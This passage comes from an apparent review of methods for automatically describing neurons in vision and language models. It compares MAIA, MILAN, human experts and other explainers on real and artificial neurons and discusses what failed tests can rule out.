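The inference can be checked for MAIA, because Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran it on real neurons. They generated pictures from the descriptions, then selected the pictures that fitted each description best and least. The table gives the difference in average activation between these two groups for ResNet-152, an image classifier. A larger difference means the description predicts the neuron's activation better.

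| Part of the network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Block 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Block 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Block 3 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| Block 4 (last) | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |

MAIA outperforms MILAN on artificial neurons, but among real neurons its advantage is clear only in the last block, where neurons are most likely to respond to whole objects like those in the artificial set. In the other blocks, the two perform about equally. In blocks 1 and 2, none of the descriptions, including the experts', predicted much. Those neurons may have no short description, or an image generator may be a poor way to test descriptions of textures and edges. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, so their figures for single blocks are noisy.

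A later test on real neurons was less favourable to MAIA. The crowd-sourced study of image neurons in which average correlations were between 0.12 and 0.19, which also appeared as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), tested MAIA and four other methods. Linear Explanations was the best by a sizeable lead, and MAIA sometimes gave no description at all. MAIA had done about as well as experts on artificial neurons, but the measures differ, so these results can't show how much worse its descriptions of real neurons were.

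With GPT-4 as the explainer, OpenAI's original input format came last of five on the neuron puzzles but had the highest average simulation score on real neurons. Lee and colleagues warn that the simulation result is biased, because they had picked half of the real neurons for high scores under the original format. On neurons drawn entirely at random, the five formats scored nearly the same. The puzzle results were only borderline significant, so this comparison is weak evidence against the inference. It mainly shows that 19 puzzles are too few. Even an explainer that solved all 19 could have a failure rate of up to 15% on puzzles of the same kind, at 95% confidence.

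People still use MAIA on real units. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) uses a compact version to label visual concepts, including SAE features, and asks it for a conclusion after 25 rounds of experiments. This version has a shorter prompt and runs on local models, whereas the 2024 tests used GPT-4V. Applying the 2024 results to it requires assuming they hold for a different explainer as well as for different neurons.

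### What a failure can rule out

The best argument for these tests is that they can eliminate bad methods. If an explainer can't recover "stripes" from a unit that responds only to stripes, there is little reason to trust it on a hidden neuron that may respond to several things. This argument assumes only that the known units are no harder for the method to explain than real neurons, which is a weaker assumption than the one needed to trust a method that passes.

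The argument is strongest for metrics. Nearly everyone would accept an output neuron's class name as a roughly correct label, and the wrong answers are the names of other classes. If a metric often ranks wrong names above right ones for output neurons, it will probably do no better on hidden neurons, where the candidates are harder to tell apart. The results of Oikarinen and colleagues are therefore a good reason to stop using correlation on a mixture of strongest and random inputs as the only score, but a weaker reason to believe that ordinary correlation picks the right explanation of a hidden neuron.

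For explainers, it matters more which known units they fail on. If a method is meant for neurons that respond to words, failing on "plants and botany" is much stronger evidence against it than failing on one of FIND's arithmetic functions, which may be harder for it. An explainer could also fail a neuron puzzle because the puzzle's invented activations don't look like a real neuron's. Testing people on the same puzzles, as Bills and colleagues did, helps show whether a puzzle is solvable.

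Rott Shaham and colleagues noticed that MAIA sometimes generated one image with a very high activation, stopped experimenting and wrote a description that fitted only that image. In one case, an underwater image led to an overly specific label. Researchers could test for this error by building an artificial neuron that responds to a broad concept, but most strongly to one narrow kind of example, and counting how often an explainer describes only the narrow kind.

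The same approach would make the check on *CoSy* harder to pass. Researchers could compare "coffee mug" with "cup" and "white coffee mug" on the same output neuron, rather than with random class names. A score that couldn't separate these would be no use for choosing between similar explanations of a hidden neuron.
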